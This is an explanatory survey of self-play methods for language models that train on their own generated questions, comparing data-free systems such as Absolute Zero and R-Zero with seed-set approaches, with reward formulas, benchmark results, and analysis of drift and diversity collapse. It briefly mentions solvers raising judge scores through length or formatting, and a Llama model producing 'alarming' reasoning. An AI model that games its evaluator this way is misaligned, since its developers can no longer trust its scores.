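# Small human seed sets versus data-free self-play in self-improving language models

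## What do "data-free" and "small seed set" mean for a self-improving language model?

A large language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, its developers improve particular abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, which has usually required large collections of questions with known answers. These collections are expensive to write and check, so several research groups have tried having the model repeatedly write its own questions, answer them and train on the results. They call this self-play, after the game programs that learn by playing against themselves.

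Self-play is one form of self-improvement, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines as repeated, automated learning without continuous human supervision. Under this definition, the learning loop must run by itself once someone has started it, but it can use outside help such as a verifier, a reward model or a stronger teacher model. A self-improving model can therefore still depend on many things people made.

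"Data-free" and "small seed set" describe two levels of that dependence. A data-free loop uses no external tasks or answers after pretraining. A loop with a seed set also uses a small collection of human-written examples, here called anchor examples, to guide the writing of new questions, to train the model directly, or both. This seed set is unrelated to the random seed that fixes a program's chance choices. Most of the relevant experiments use open models of up to about 14 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general reasoning, so their results may not apply to much larger systems or other kinds of work.

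### Once round the loop

A self-play loop has a proposer, which writes the tasks, a solver, which answers them, and a verifier, which decides if an answer is right. One model often plays both proposer and solver under different prompts. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) built about the simplest version of this loop, using a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The proposer received a single instruction to write an arithmetic problem with unpredictable numbers of up to three digits, without solving it. At the start of training, it wrote 563 + 247 − 189.

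The solver now answers the same question several times. Its answers can differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Chen and colleagues drew four answers per question. Suppose three are 621 and one is 631. There is no answer key, so the verifier is a vote. The most frequent answer, 621, becomes the pseudo-label, which the loop treats as correct. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0. The pass rate, the share of answers that count as correct, is three quarters.

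The proposer also earns a reward, which is 1 if the solver's four answers partly agree and 0 if they all agree (the question was too easy) or all differ (too hard). Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded outputs more likely, and the next round starts from a slightly different proposer and solver. Nobody gave the proposer a harder problem to copy, but by the tenth training step it was writing 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and by the twentieth 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111.

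On a separate test of three-digit multiplication, the model's accuracy rose from 79% to about 95%. Most of the gain seems to have come from training the solver, since a version that trained only the solver still reached 93%.

The twentieth-step problem also shows a weakness in this loop. In the solution Chen and colleagues print, the solver truncates 3.69 to 3 and answers 235, when the true value is about 235.69. If most of the sampled answers made the same mistake, the vote would reward it and training would reinforce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For programming tasks, they replaced the vote with unit tests, which run the solver's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs. These tests are more reliable than a vote, although the proposer wrote them too.

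### Learning from checkable answers

Each round ends with a reinforcement learning update, in which the model tries something, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The relevant variant is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions from experts or from a stronger model. With verifiable rewards, the training data need only contain a question and a reference answer. The model writes its own reasoning and is scored only on its final answer, typically 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. A person doesn't have to write the question or the answer, so in self-play the proposer supplies the question and the verifier supplies a substitute for the reference answer.

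Many of these loops use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each question the model samples a group of outputs and the verifier scores them. Each output then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should have done. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. GRPO also caps the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy.

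For the four answers above, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The three answers of 621 each get an advantage of +0.58, and the answer of 631 gets −1.73. These advantages would be the same even if 631 were the right answer.

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the question. That is why these loops reward the proposer for questions of middling difficulty. Rare successes get large advantages. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, and if only one were correct, its advantage would be nearly 8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the hardest prompts, where only a few samples succeed, can give a strong training signal for this reason. This helps when the reference answer is right, but the signal is just as strong when a rare output matches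 a wrong reference answer.

### From no tasks to a full dataset

Published systems differ widely in how much task material people give them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no starting tasks. Zhao and colleagues start Absolute Zero from one trivial task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and consider even that optional. Chen and colleagues provide more, giving their system a topic prompt such as an instruction to write arithmetic problems.

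These systems differ less than their order suggests. Huang and colleagues also chose the subject, mathematics, for their proposer. Chen and colleagues included a few sample test cases, filled with random numbers, in their programming prompt to show the expected format. They left out example problems to avoid biasing the proposer. All three systems count as data-free in the usual sense.

Using human-written examples is a more fundamental difference. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents R-Few, a system that takes its anchor examples from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. R-Few uses 1% or 5% of the collection, roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples, and shows the proposer between zero and five at a time. These sets are small relative to the full dataset, but few teams would want to write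 11,600 good questions by hand.

Further up the order, a loop can draw on a corpus of documents. In SPICE, a system that Yu, Liang and colleagues use for comparison, the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer it takes from the text. A corpus may hold far more human writing than any seed set, but nobody has to write questions or answers for it, so its place in the order depends on whether we count the amount of human text or the work of writing questions and answers. Ordinary training on a full labelled dataset is at the top. General-Reasoner, another of their comparisons, learns from all 232,000 WebInstruct items and needs no proposer because the dataset already contains human questions.

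### What people still supply to a data-free loop

The largest contribution is the pretraining text. A proposer can write an algebra problem because it was trained on many of them, and that text shapes what it writes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models generate queries without seed data and compared the queries by meaning. The distributions differed markedly, which the researchers attributed to differences in pretraining. A data-free loop starts from the distribution its base model learned in pretraining, so changing the base model changes the starting point.

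People also write the prompts, which takes more work than the phrase "a single prompt" implies. The algebra prompt of Chen and colleagues required integer coefficients and a unique solution. It also told the proposer to write three problems and keep the last, to get more variety. They report having to revise prompts by hand to keep the questions within bounds, which they concede is a possible source of bias. Similarly, *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to call software tools "without any human-authored data" but takes a set of domain configurations as an input to each round.

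Each loop also needs a verifier. In Absolute Zero, this is a Python interpreter, plus a list of forbidden software packages and a rule that a program must give the same output when run twice. R-Zero relies on a vote, and Huang and colleagues confined it to mathematics partly because mathematical answers are objective enough to vote on. The verifier limits which subjects a model can learn this way, since a Python interpreter, for example, is little help in improving essays.

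People also choose the reward formula, which defines what counts as a good question. Chen and colleagues give full marks to any question on which the solver's answers partly agree. Huang and colleagues give the highest reward to questions that split the solver's answers evenly, subtract a penalty for repetition, and discard questions outside a chosen band of difficulty. The same base model therefore gets a different curriculum under each formula.

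Finally, someone decides when to stop training, and that choice affects the result. Huang and colleagues found that their models' scores fell if training went on too long. Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy that each run reached over 100 training steps. Finding the best step requires a test set with known answers, which a data-free loop is meant to do without. A developer who had no such questions would need another way to tell that accuracy had peaked.

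"Data-free" is still a meaningful label. Writing a prompt and a reward formula takes far less work than writing thousands of questions, and that work need not grow with the training. But the term only means that the training loop uses no external tasks or answers, and people can still decide almost everything about the loop's direction.

### Where the two approaches came from

Much of the appeal of the data-free idea comes from the board game Go. The early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first trained on thousands of games between human players. Their successor skipped that step and began with random moves (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

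A second experiment tests the value of human data more directly. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate expert moves. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Learning to play like a human turned out to limit how well the network played Go.

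*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists what people built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a function that scores a finished game, and the symmetries of the board. The scoring function matters most for the comparison with language, because the rules identify the winner of every finished game without error, however strange the play. The rules also guarantee that every position the program encounters is a real Go position, whereas a language model's proposer can write a question that is ambiguous or has no answer. A vote among the solver's own answers is a much less reliable way to score answers than the rules of Go are to score games. Running code comes closer, since the interpreter reliably shows what a program outputs.

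AlphaZero, the next program, reached superhuman play in chess and shogi within 24 hours from the rules alone, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). But it was still not a general learner. It learned each game separately, and a network that has learned one game cannot play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Self-play on language tasks aims for broader ability, usually with a worse verifier.

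*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is a simpler forerunner of the seed-set approach. The goal was to teach OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example. To get new tasks, they showed the model eight existing instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for more. A filter dropped any new instruction whose wording was too close to an existing one. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions, and training GPT-3 on them raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

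Self-Instruct used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, so it was not a self-play loop in the present sense. It also had no verifier to check the answers, and many wrong ones stayed in the data. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 200 items and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the outputs to be correct and acceptable; 54% of the items were sound in every part. The model was much better at inventing plausible tasks than at answering them. GPT-3 still improved, largely because it could barely follow instructions before, and noisy examples were enough to teach it the format. A model that already reasons fairly well has less to gain from data in which about four in ten answers are wrong.

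Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that human data may limit what a system can learn. Zhao and colleagues extend this argument to language models, which might one day learn little from tasks that people set. Yu, Liang and colleagues counter that language-model loops without human guidance tend to drift away from what is correct and return to familiar questions, and that a few human examples can keep them stable. But Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that a loop can amplify the biases of its seed set, and say that researchers have hardly studied how the set's size and composition affect the results. Does a loop explore more widely without human examples, and how much control over what the model learns do its developers give up?

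## How does a model train itself with no external data, and how much does it gain?

Chen and colleagues' arithmetic loop was a small demonstration. Two other systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, applied the same idea and were evaluated on standard tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter as its verifier and R-Zero uses a vote, and much of each design follows from that choice.

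### Absolute Zero: questions from programs

Every task in Absolute Zero consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns, with one of the three hidden for the solver to work out. For example, a program that sorts a list and returns the second item would return 5 for the list 5, 2, 9. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the list and has to predict the 5. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 5 and has to find any list that produces it, such as 5, 1. In an induction task, it gets several lists with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. Zhao and colleagues test that program on half of the pairs, which they hold back from the solver, so a program that only lists the known cases will fail.

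The same model proposes tasks and solves them. For a deduction or abduction task, it writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't have to work it out when proposing the task. For an induction task, the training loop picks a program from stored earlier tasks, and the model writes new inputs and a description.

The store begins with a single trivial task supplied by people, the identity function. Before training starts, the base model generates tasks using this one as an example, then generates more using some of the new tasks as examples, until the store holds four batches of valid tasks. The model's weights do not change during this stage. During training, each prompt for a deduction or abduction task includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to the proposer to write a different one. Every valid task goes into the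 store, including those that earned no reward.

The solver attempts each new task several times to determine the proposer's reward, which is 1 minus the pass rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Harder tasks therefore bring a higher reward as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. One success in eight attempts gives the proposer 0.875, while six give it 0.25. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and either role gets −1 for a badly formatted response. A single update then trains both roles. It resembles GRPO, but compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task (six averages in all) instead of the average for the same question.

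Zhao and colleagues presented the system at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The overall score is the mean of two averages, one across three coding tests and the other across six mathematics tests. Training raised the code-specialised version's overall score from 40.2 to 50.4, with coding rising from 56.6 to 61.6 and mathematics from 23.9 to 39.1. The general version's overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8.

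The mathematics gain is surprising, because the loop trains the model only on code. Models that other groups trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Some of the tests are small, though. The 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, has 30 problems, and the code version went from solving 2 of them to solving 6.

The score of 50.4 was also the highest of any 7-billion-parameter model in the comparison, including those trained on human questions. The next best was Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 curated mathematics problems and scored 48.6. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that version, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. SimpleRL-Zoo, which also started from the general version, used 8,500 human problems and scored 46.3. On this evidence,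 data-free training did about as well as training on several thousand human problems, and a little worse than training on tens of thousands.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the general version to see which ones mattered. The full system scored 46.8. The score fell to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone and to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks. When they trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer, the score was 45.4, so about four fifths of the improvement remained without any training in how to propose tasks.

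### R-Zero: questions that split the vote

An interpreter can't check the answer to a problem written in words, so R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, relies on the solver's own majority answer instead. It starts with two copies of one base model and trains them separately in alternating phases, one as the proposer and the other as the solver.

First, the solver stays fixed while the proposer trains for five steps. The prompt casts the proposer as a setter of competition problems and asks for one that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times. The vote supplies the pseudo-label, and *p* is the pass rate. The proposer then earns:

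reward = max(0, 1 − 2|*p* − ½| − cluster size ÷ batch size)

The first part, 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly half of the answers agree. The last part penalizes repetition. The loop groups questions in each batch that have heavily overlapping wording, then subtracts from each question's score the fraction of the batch that its group makes up.

Suppose seven of the ten answers agree. Then *p* is 0.7 and the first part is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. In a batch of 128, a question unlike any other loses less than 0.01, so it keeps nearly all of the 0.6. If half the batch consists of near-copies of one another, each of them loses 0.5 and keeps 0.1.

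Next, the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the loop keeps only the questions on which three to seven answers agree. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps, with the pseudo-labels as reference answers. The main results come from three rounds of this process, and performance declines if training continues.

The proposer is also prompted to give the answer, but the label comes from the vote. Chen and colleagues justify this kind of choice by noting that the proposer and solver come from the same pretrained model, so there is no particular reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's.

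As in the arithmetic loop, the vote can reward a shared mistake, because *p* measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose the right answer is 48, and the solver answers 36 seven times, 48 twice and 40 once. The proposer still earns 0.6 and the question still passes the filter. A question with a missing condition might split the answers evenly and earn the proposer the full reward. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove some bad questions, because very low agreement often signals an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. But a flawed question still passes if a moderate number of answers happen to agree, and the share of correct labels fell from round to round.

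### How hard should a question be?

Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for aiming at 50%. If the solver earns 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*). They draw on earlier work for this bound:

distance from the best possible solver ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 2β²

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β is a fixed setting of the training objective. The right-hand side is largest at *p* = ½, so the guaranteed room for improvement is greatest for questions at that level. With rewards of 0 or 1, the average size of the advantages in a GRPO group is also largest there. It equals 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 1 when half of the answers are correct, 0.92 at 70% and 0.6 at 90%.

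In practice, this is a better argument for using questions of middling difficulty than for aiming at an exact target. The bound is a minimum, so the solver could learn more from a harder question. It is also fairly flat around the middle. At *p* = 0.7 it is still at 84% of its peak, whereas R-Zero's reward has dropped to 60% of its own. And the bound applies when the solver's reward tracks real success, which a vote cannot ensure.

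Other systems use quite different formulas. The table shows the proposer's reward, before penalties, by how many of the solver's ten answers count as correct.

| System | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between Absolute Zero and R-Zero makes sense given their verifiers. Absolute Zero checks answers with an interpreter, whose output is correct even if only two attempts in ten match it, so a very hard task is still useful for training. R-Zero relies only on agreement among the model's own answers, so when just two in ten agree, the label is probably not worth learning from.

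### What R-Zero gained

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models, whose developers had continued the training of Meta's Llama models. They also ran Absolute Zero on all four, along with a version of R-Zero in which the proposer never trains. These are the averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Base model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero with untrained proposer | R-Zero |
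|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 46.42 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.68 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.23 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.60 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

(The running text of the R-Zero paper gives slightly different averages for the Qwen models.)

The gains are 7.4 and 5.1 points on the Qwen models but only 2.7 and 2.1 on OctoThinker. They are also uneven across tests. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, rose from 38.2 to 52.9, while its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 10.3 to 9.6.

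R-Zero beats Absolute Zero in every row, but R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains on code, so a mathematics test favours R-Zero. On three tests of general reasoning, R-Zero led on three of the four models, with its smallest lead, 0.1 points, on Qwen3-8B-Base. On the fourth model, OctoThinker-3B, Absolute Zero scored 16.0 and R-Zero scored 11.1.

Training the proposer matters more here than it did in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, Qwen3-4B-Base and the two OctoThinker models got about a third or less of the mathematics gain they got with a trained one. Qwen3-8B-Base got about two thirds, but its general reasoning score fell from 31.98 to 31.29, whereas with a trained proposer it rose to 34.50.

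The other components matter too. On Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the filter lowered it less, to 47.4, but reduced the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. That is almost exactly the base model's score, so training the solver on unfiltered questions added almost nothing outside mathematics.

Huang and colleagues also tried having one model play both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and then fell, while the two separate models kept improving until the third round and reached 49.1. The single model's pseudo-labels were less accurate from the start. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model is overconfident because it is answering its own questions. Absolute Zero may avoid this problem because its answers come from the interpreter.

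R-Zero does not depend on prompting its proposer for mathematics questions. When Huang and colleagues let the proposer write questions of any kind, the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 53.7 to 54.3, and its general reasoning scores also rose. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.9 to 49.6.

The size of the gain depends on the score before training, which is hard to establish. Huang and colleagues report two different scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning: 50.58 in one place and 37.38 in another. R-Zero's score of 55.47 is therefore a gain of either about 5 points or about 18. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero themselves on the same two Qwen3 models and the same seven mathematics tests. They measured a rise from 44.3 to 48.4 on the smaller model and from 45.4 to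 51.2 on the larger. A gain of 4 to 7 points in mathematics on these models therefore looks reliable, even though the two groups disagree about the exact scores.

### Starting from just a topic

Besides arithmetic, Chen and colleagues tested their topic-prompted system, Self-Questioning Language Models, on algebra word problems and programming. Accuracy rose from 44% to 60% on 100 linear-equation problems, and from 32% to 39% (about nine more problems solved) on 123 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces.

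A base model sometimes loses marks because it fails to put its answer in the format that the test expects, and almost any training will fix that. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues ran a version of the loop that rewarded the solver only for correct formatting. In multiplication, this added 4 points, compared with 16 for the full method. In algebra, it raised accuracy from 44% to 55%, compared with 60% for the full method, so rewarding formatting alone produced about 70% of the gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining difference is a real gain in reasoning. That seems right, but in algebra it is about 5 points of the full 16-point gain. The main comparisons for Absolute Zero and R-Zero have no such control, and better formatting may account for part of their gains too.

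In programming, the solver's reward is the fraction of the proposer's five unit tests that its program passes, and the proposer receives a reward of 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. The proposer can therefore be rewarded for a mistake, because if one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loop has no safeguard against unreasonable questions.

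Chen and colleagues also varied how often the proposer trains. Training it every fifth step worked well in all three subjects. When the proposer never trained, accuracy was 56% in algebra and 34% in programming, compared with 60% and 39% when it did. In another test, they had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions before training began and told it to cover a wide range of difficulty. Those questions were less varied than the ones a proposer wrote during training, and the solver learned less from them. Chen and colleagues think that a model benefits little from an instruction to be diverse or difficult, but does benefit from a numerical signal that changes as the solver improves.

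### Tasks with no right answer

Voting works only if answers can match. Ten versions of a resignation letter will all be different, and a code interpreter can't determine which is best. A developer could use another language model to judge them, but if the judge stays fixed, the solver can improve only as far as the judge can distinguish good answers from better ones. The solver may also learn to get higher scores through length or formatting. Two systems from 2026 address this problem, one by doing without a judge and the other by training the judge along with the solver.

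Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the vote with hints. The proposer writes a request together with a hint about how to answer it well. The solver first answers without seeing the hint. The loop then calculates how likely the solver would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

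Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model writes one at a time. A large δ means the hint would have led the solver to write something quite different. Huang, Liu and colleagues think this happens only if the request was hard for the solver and the hint supplied something the solver lacked. The proposer therefore earns δ, minus penalties for repetition and for hints longer than 200 characters.

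The solver then answers the same request again with the hint. The new answer is treated as preferred and the first as rejected, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the solver to make the preferred answer relatively more likely. The solver does not see the hint during this training, so it learns to write that kind of answer without help.

Nothing in the loop checks that the hinted answer is better. δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a helpful one. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of G-Zero gets close to the best possible solver, but the remaining error grows with the amount of mislabelled data, so the guarantee is useful only if most hinted answers are improvements.

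They also discard the half of the pairs with the largest δ, partly because those hints may have given the answer away. The solver therefore trains on small shifts, even though the loop rewards the proposer for large ones. In the remaining pairs δ averaged about 0.05, so the hint lowered the probability of a typical token by roughly 5%. The filter raised the average score only slightly, from 34.65 to 34.96.

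G-Zero's gains are modest. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from the same instruction-following test, marked in different ways. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test, the Llama model improved from 24.1 to 27.9, but the Qwen model fell from 8.9 to 8.5. The Qwen model did improve on the 2025 AIME, from 7.2 to 12.4, even though less than a tenth of its training pairs were about mathematics.

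J-Zero keeps a judge and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge scores each of the solver's answers between 0 and 1. The solver's reward is that score, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for repetition. The loop then picks the proposer's questions on which the solver's scores vary most, for much the same reason that R-Zero picks questions that split the vote.

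The judge needs training examples that do not come from its own judgments. Chu and colleagues get them from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into at most five smaller ones, the solver completes each, and the proposer combines the results. This combined answer should be better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

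Chu and colleagues checked both assumptions by asking a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer was better. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later on. The combined answer won only 21% of the time in the first round and did not pass 50% until the fourth, but it won 70 to 80% of the time by the later rounds. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, only about 55% of its first-round labels were right, little better than chance.

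J-Zero nevertheless gained far more than G-Zero. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. In the same experiments, R-Zero reached 49.6 and 12.7, and G-Zero reached 47.4 and 10.9. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two.

Training the judge explains only part of the gain. When Chu and colleagues left the judge fixed, the scores still reached 52.7 on checkable tests and 16.4 on open-ended ones, which is over four fifths of the first gain and about 60% of the second. The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers had trained on preference data that people helped to curate. Much of J-Zero's advantage may therefore come from human judgements already in the judge. Other language models marked the open-ended tests, and they may share some of the judge's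 preferences.

Both papers have "zero data" in their titles, but their systems' prompts contain two hand-written sample requests, which are, strictly speaking, a seed set of two. One asks for a resignation email and the other for an explanation of a Kalman filter, a technique for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. Neither group reports results without the samples, so it is hard to say how much they shape the questions.

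### The choice of base model

Most of the large gains come from Qwen models. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the code version of Qwen2.5-7B but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B. J-Zero added 9.5 and 11.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base on its two groups of tests, but 1.9 and 0.4 to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When Huang, Liu and colleagues tried R-Zero on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its average over their seven scores fell from 42.8 to 40.9. Llama gained more than Qwen in at least one case, when Chen and colleagues improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by roughly 15 points on Codeforces problems, about twice as much as the Qwen model. The Llama model trained with Absolute Zero also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming.

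Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger base models gain more. Within one family of code models, Absolute Zero added 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. R-Zero, however, helped the smaller Qwen3 model more than the larger one. A developer who starts from a different base model cannot count on gains as large as those reported for Qwen.

All of these loops still rely on the human text used in pretraining. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no human text at all. It starts with a network with random weights and trains it to predict the outputs of programs written by a generator. The generator gets a higher reward for programs that push the network further in the direction in which it has recently been learning. The network's predictions of natural data still improve steadily with more computation, and it learns to pick up simple tasks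 from examples in its prompt. This is far from solving competition mathematics, but it suggests that a model can learn something useful about human data from programs alone.

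## How do the model's own questions drift and lose diversity?

The questions in a data-free loop can go wrong in two ways. In concept drift, the questions and their answers move away from what is correct or meaningful as the model trains on its own mistakes. In diversity collapse, the questions narrow to a few familiar kinds. Yu, Liang and colleagues think these problems explain why systems such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero tend to stop improving early.

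Elsewhere in machine learning, "concept drift" usually means that the world has changed while the model stayed the same, as when spammers change their tactics and a spam filter gets worse. In a self-play loop, the right answers stay the same and the model moves away from them.

One of R-Zero's fourth-round questions is a good example of drift, although *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence that R-Zero's problems become more sophisticated. The question asks how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged if the vowels stay together in alphabetical order and no two identical letters are adjacent. Alphabetical order puts the word's two As side by side, so no arrangement qualifies. The question then asks for the probability that such an arrangement ends in M, which is undefined because there are no such arrangements.

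In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) trained R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and sorted its questions by meaning into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters, but R-Zero's covered only 65. One cluster held 951 questions, over a third of the total, and almost all of them were versions of the same problem about dividing polynomials, such as finding the smallest *n* for which xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by x³ + x² + x + 1.

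### How the loop reinforces its own habits

A proposer mostly writes the kinds of question it already finds likely, and only the questions it writes can earn a reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each kind of question gets a push of:

push = how often the proposer writes it × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a proposer writes polynomial problems 30% of the time and geometry problems 5% of the time, and both earn a reward of 0.6 when the average is 0.5. Training reinforces each kind in proportion to its frequency times its reward above the average, which is 0.03 for polynomials and 0.005 for geometry. Training therefore reinforces polynomials six times as strongly for the same reward, and the proposer writes even more of them in the next round. Kinds of question that the proposer never writes get no reinforcement.

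Pretraining determines which kinds of question have this head start. Yu, Mou and colleagues expect proposers to favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer, more demanding ones, such as logical paradoxes. They are most concerned about subjects where no program can check the answers.

However, a reliable verifier does not prevent narrowing. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracks entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, in models trained with Absolute Zero. Entropy fell during training, even though a Python interpreter supplied the reference answers. Entropy stayed higher when the proposer was not trained.

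Drift depends much more on the verifier. R-Zero's vote can reward shared mistakes and flawed questions, and training can then make both more common in the next round.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly correctness declines. They ran R-Zero for five rounds on two Qwen3 models, but trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of a vote. Between 56% and 81% of those answers were correct in the first round, depending on the model and settings, but only 32% to 39% were correct in the last. Among the last-round questions in the difficulty range used for training, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, judged about nine in ten to be well posed but only about three in ten to have the right answer.

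Dineen and colleagues also tried to force more variety by blocking a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch. The questions became much more varied, but their answers still became less accurate from round to round. A developer who fixes diversity collapse may therefore still have to deal with drift.

### Why R-Zero's questions grew longer

Yu, Liang and colleagues compared the questions from R-Zero with those from R-Few, their version of the loop that uses human examples. They measured diversity by the two-word sequences in the questions. R-Zero's score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became far longer. R-Few's questions stayed about as long and as diverse as at the start.

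A longer question contains more word pairs even if it asks nothing new. Here is an invented example: "A shop sells pens for 3 dollars each. What do 14 pens cost?" A padded version might be: "A shop by the harbour, which opened in 1962 and employs 9 people, sells pens for 3 dollars each and notebooks for 8. On a rainy Tuesday, what do 14 pens cost?" The short version has 12 different pairs of neighbouring words and the padded one has 31, but both ask for 3 × 14. (This matters for scores that count different pairs. A score that divides by the total number of pairs would be 100% for both questions, and it tends to fall in longer texts, where common pairs recur.)

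Padding can also make a question look harder. The padded version contains three irrelevant numbers, and a small model that uses one of them will get the wrong answer. If padding raised the model's error rate from 10% to 20%, the measured difficulty would double even though the mathematics was no harder.

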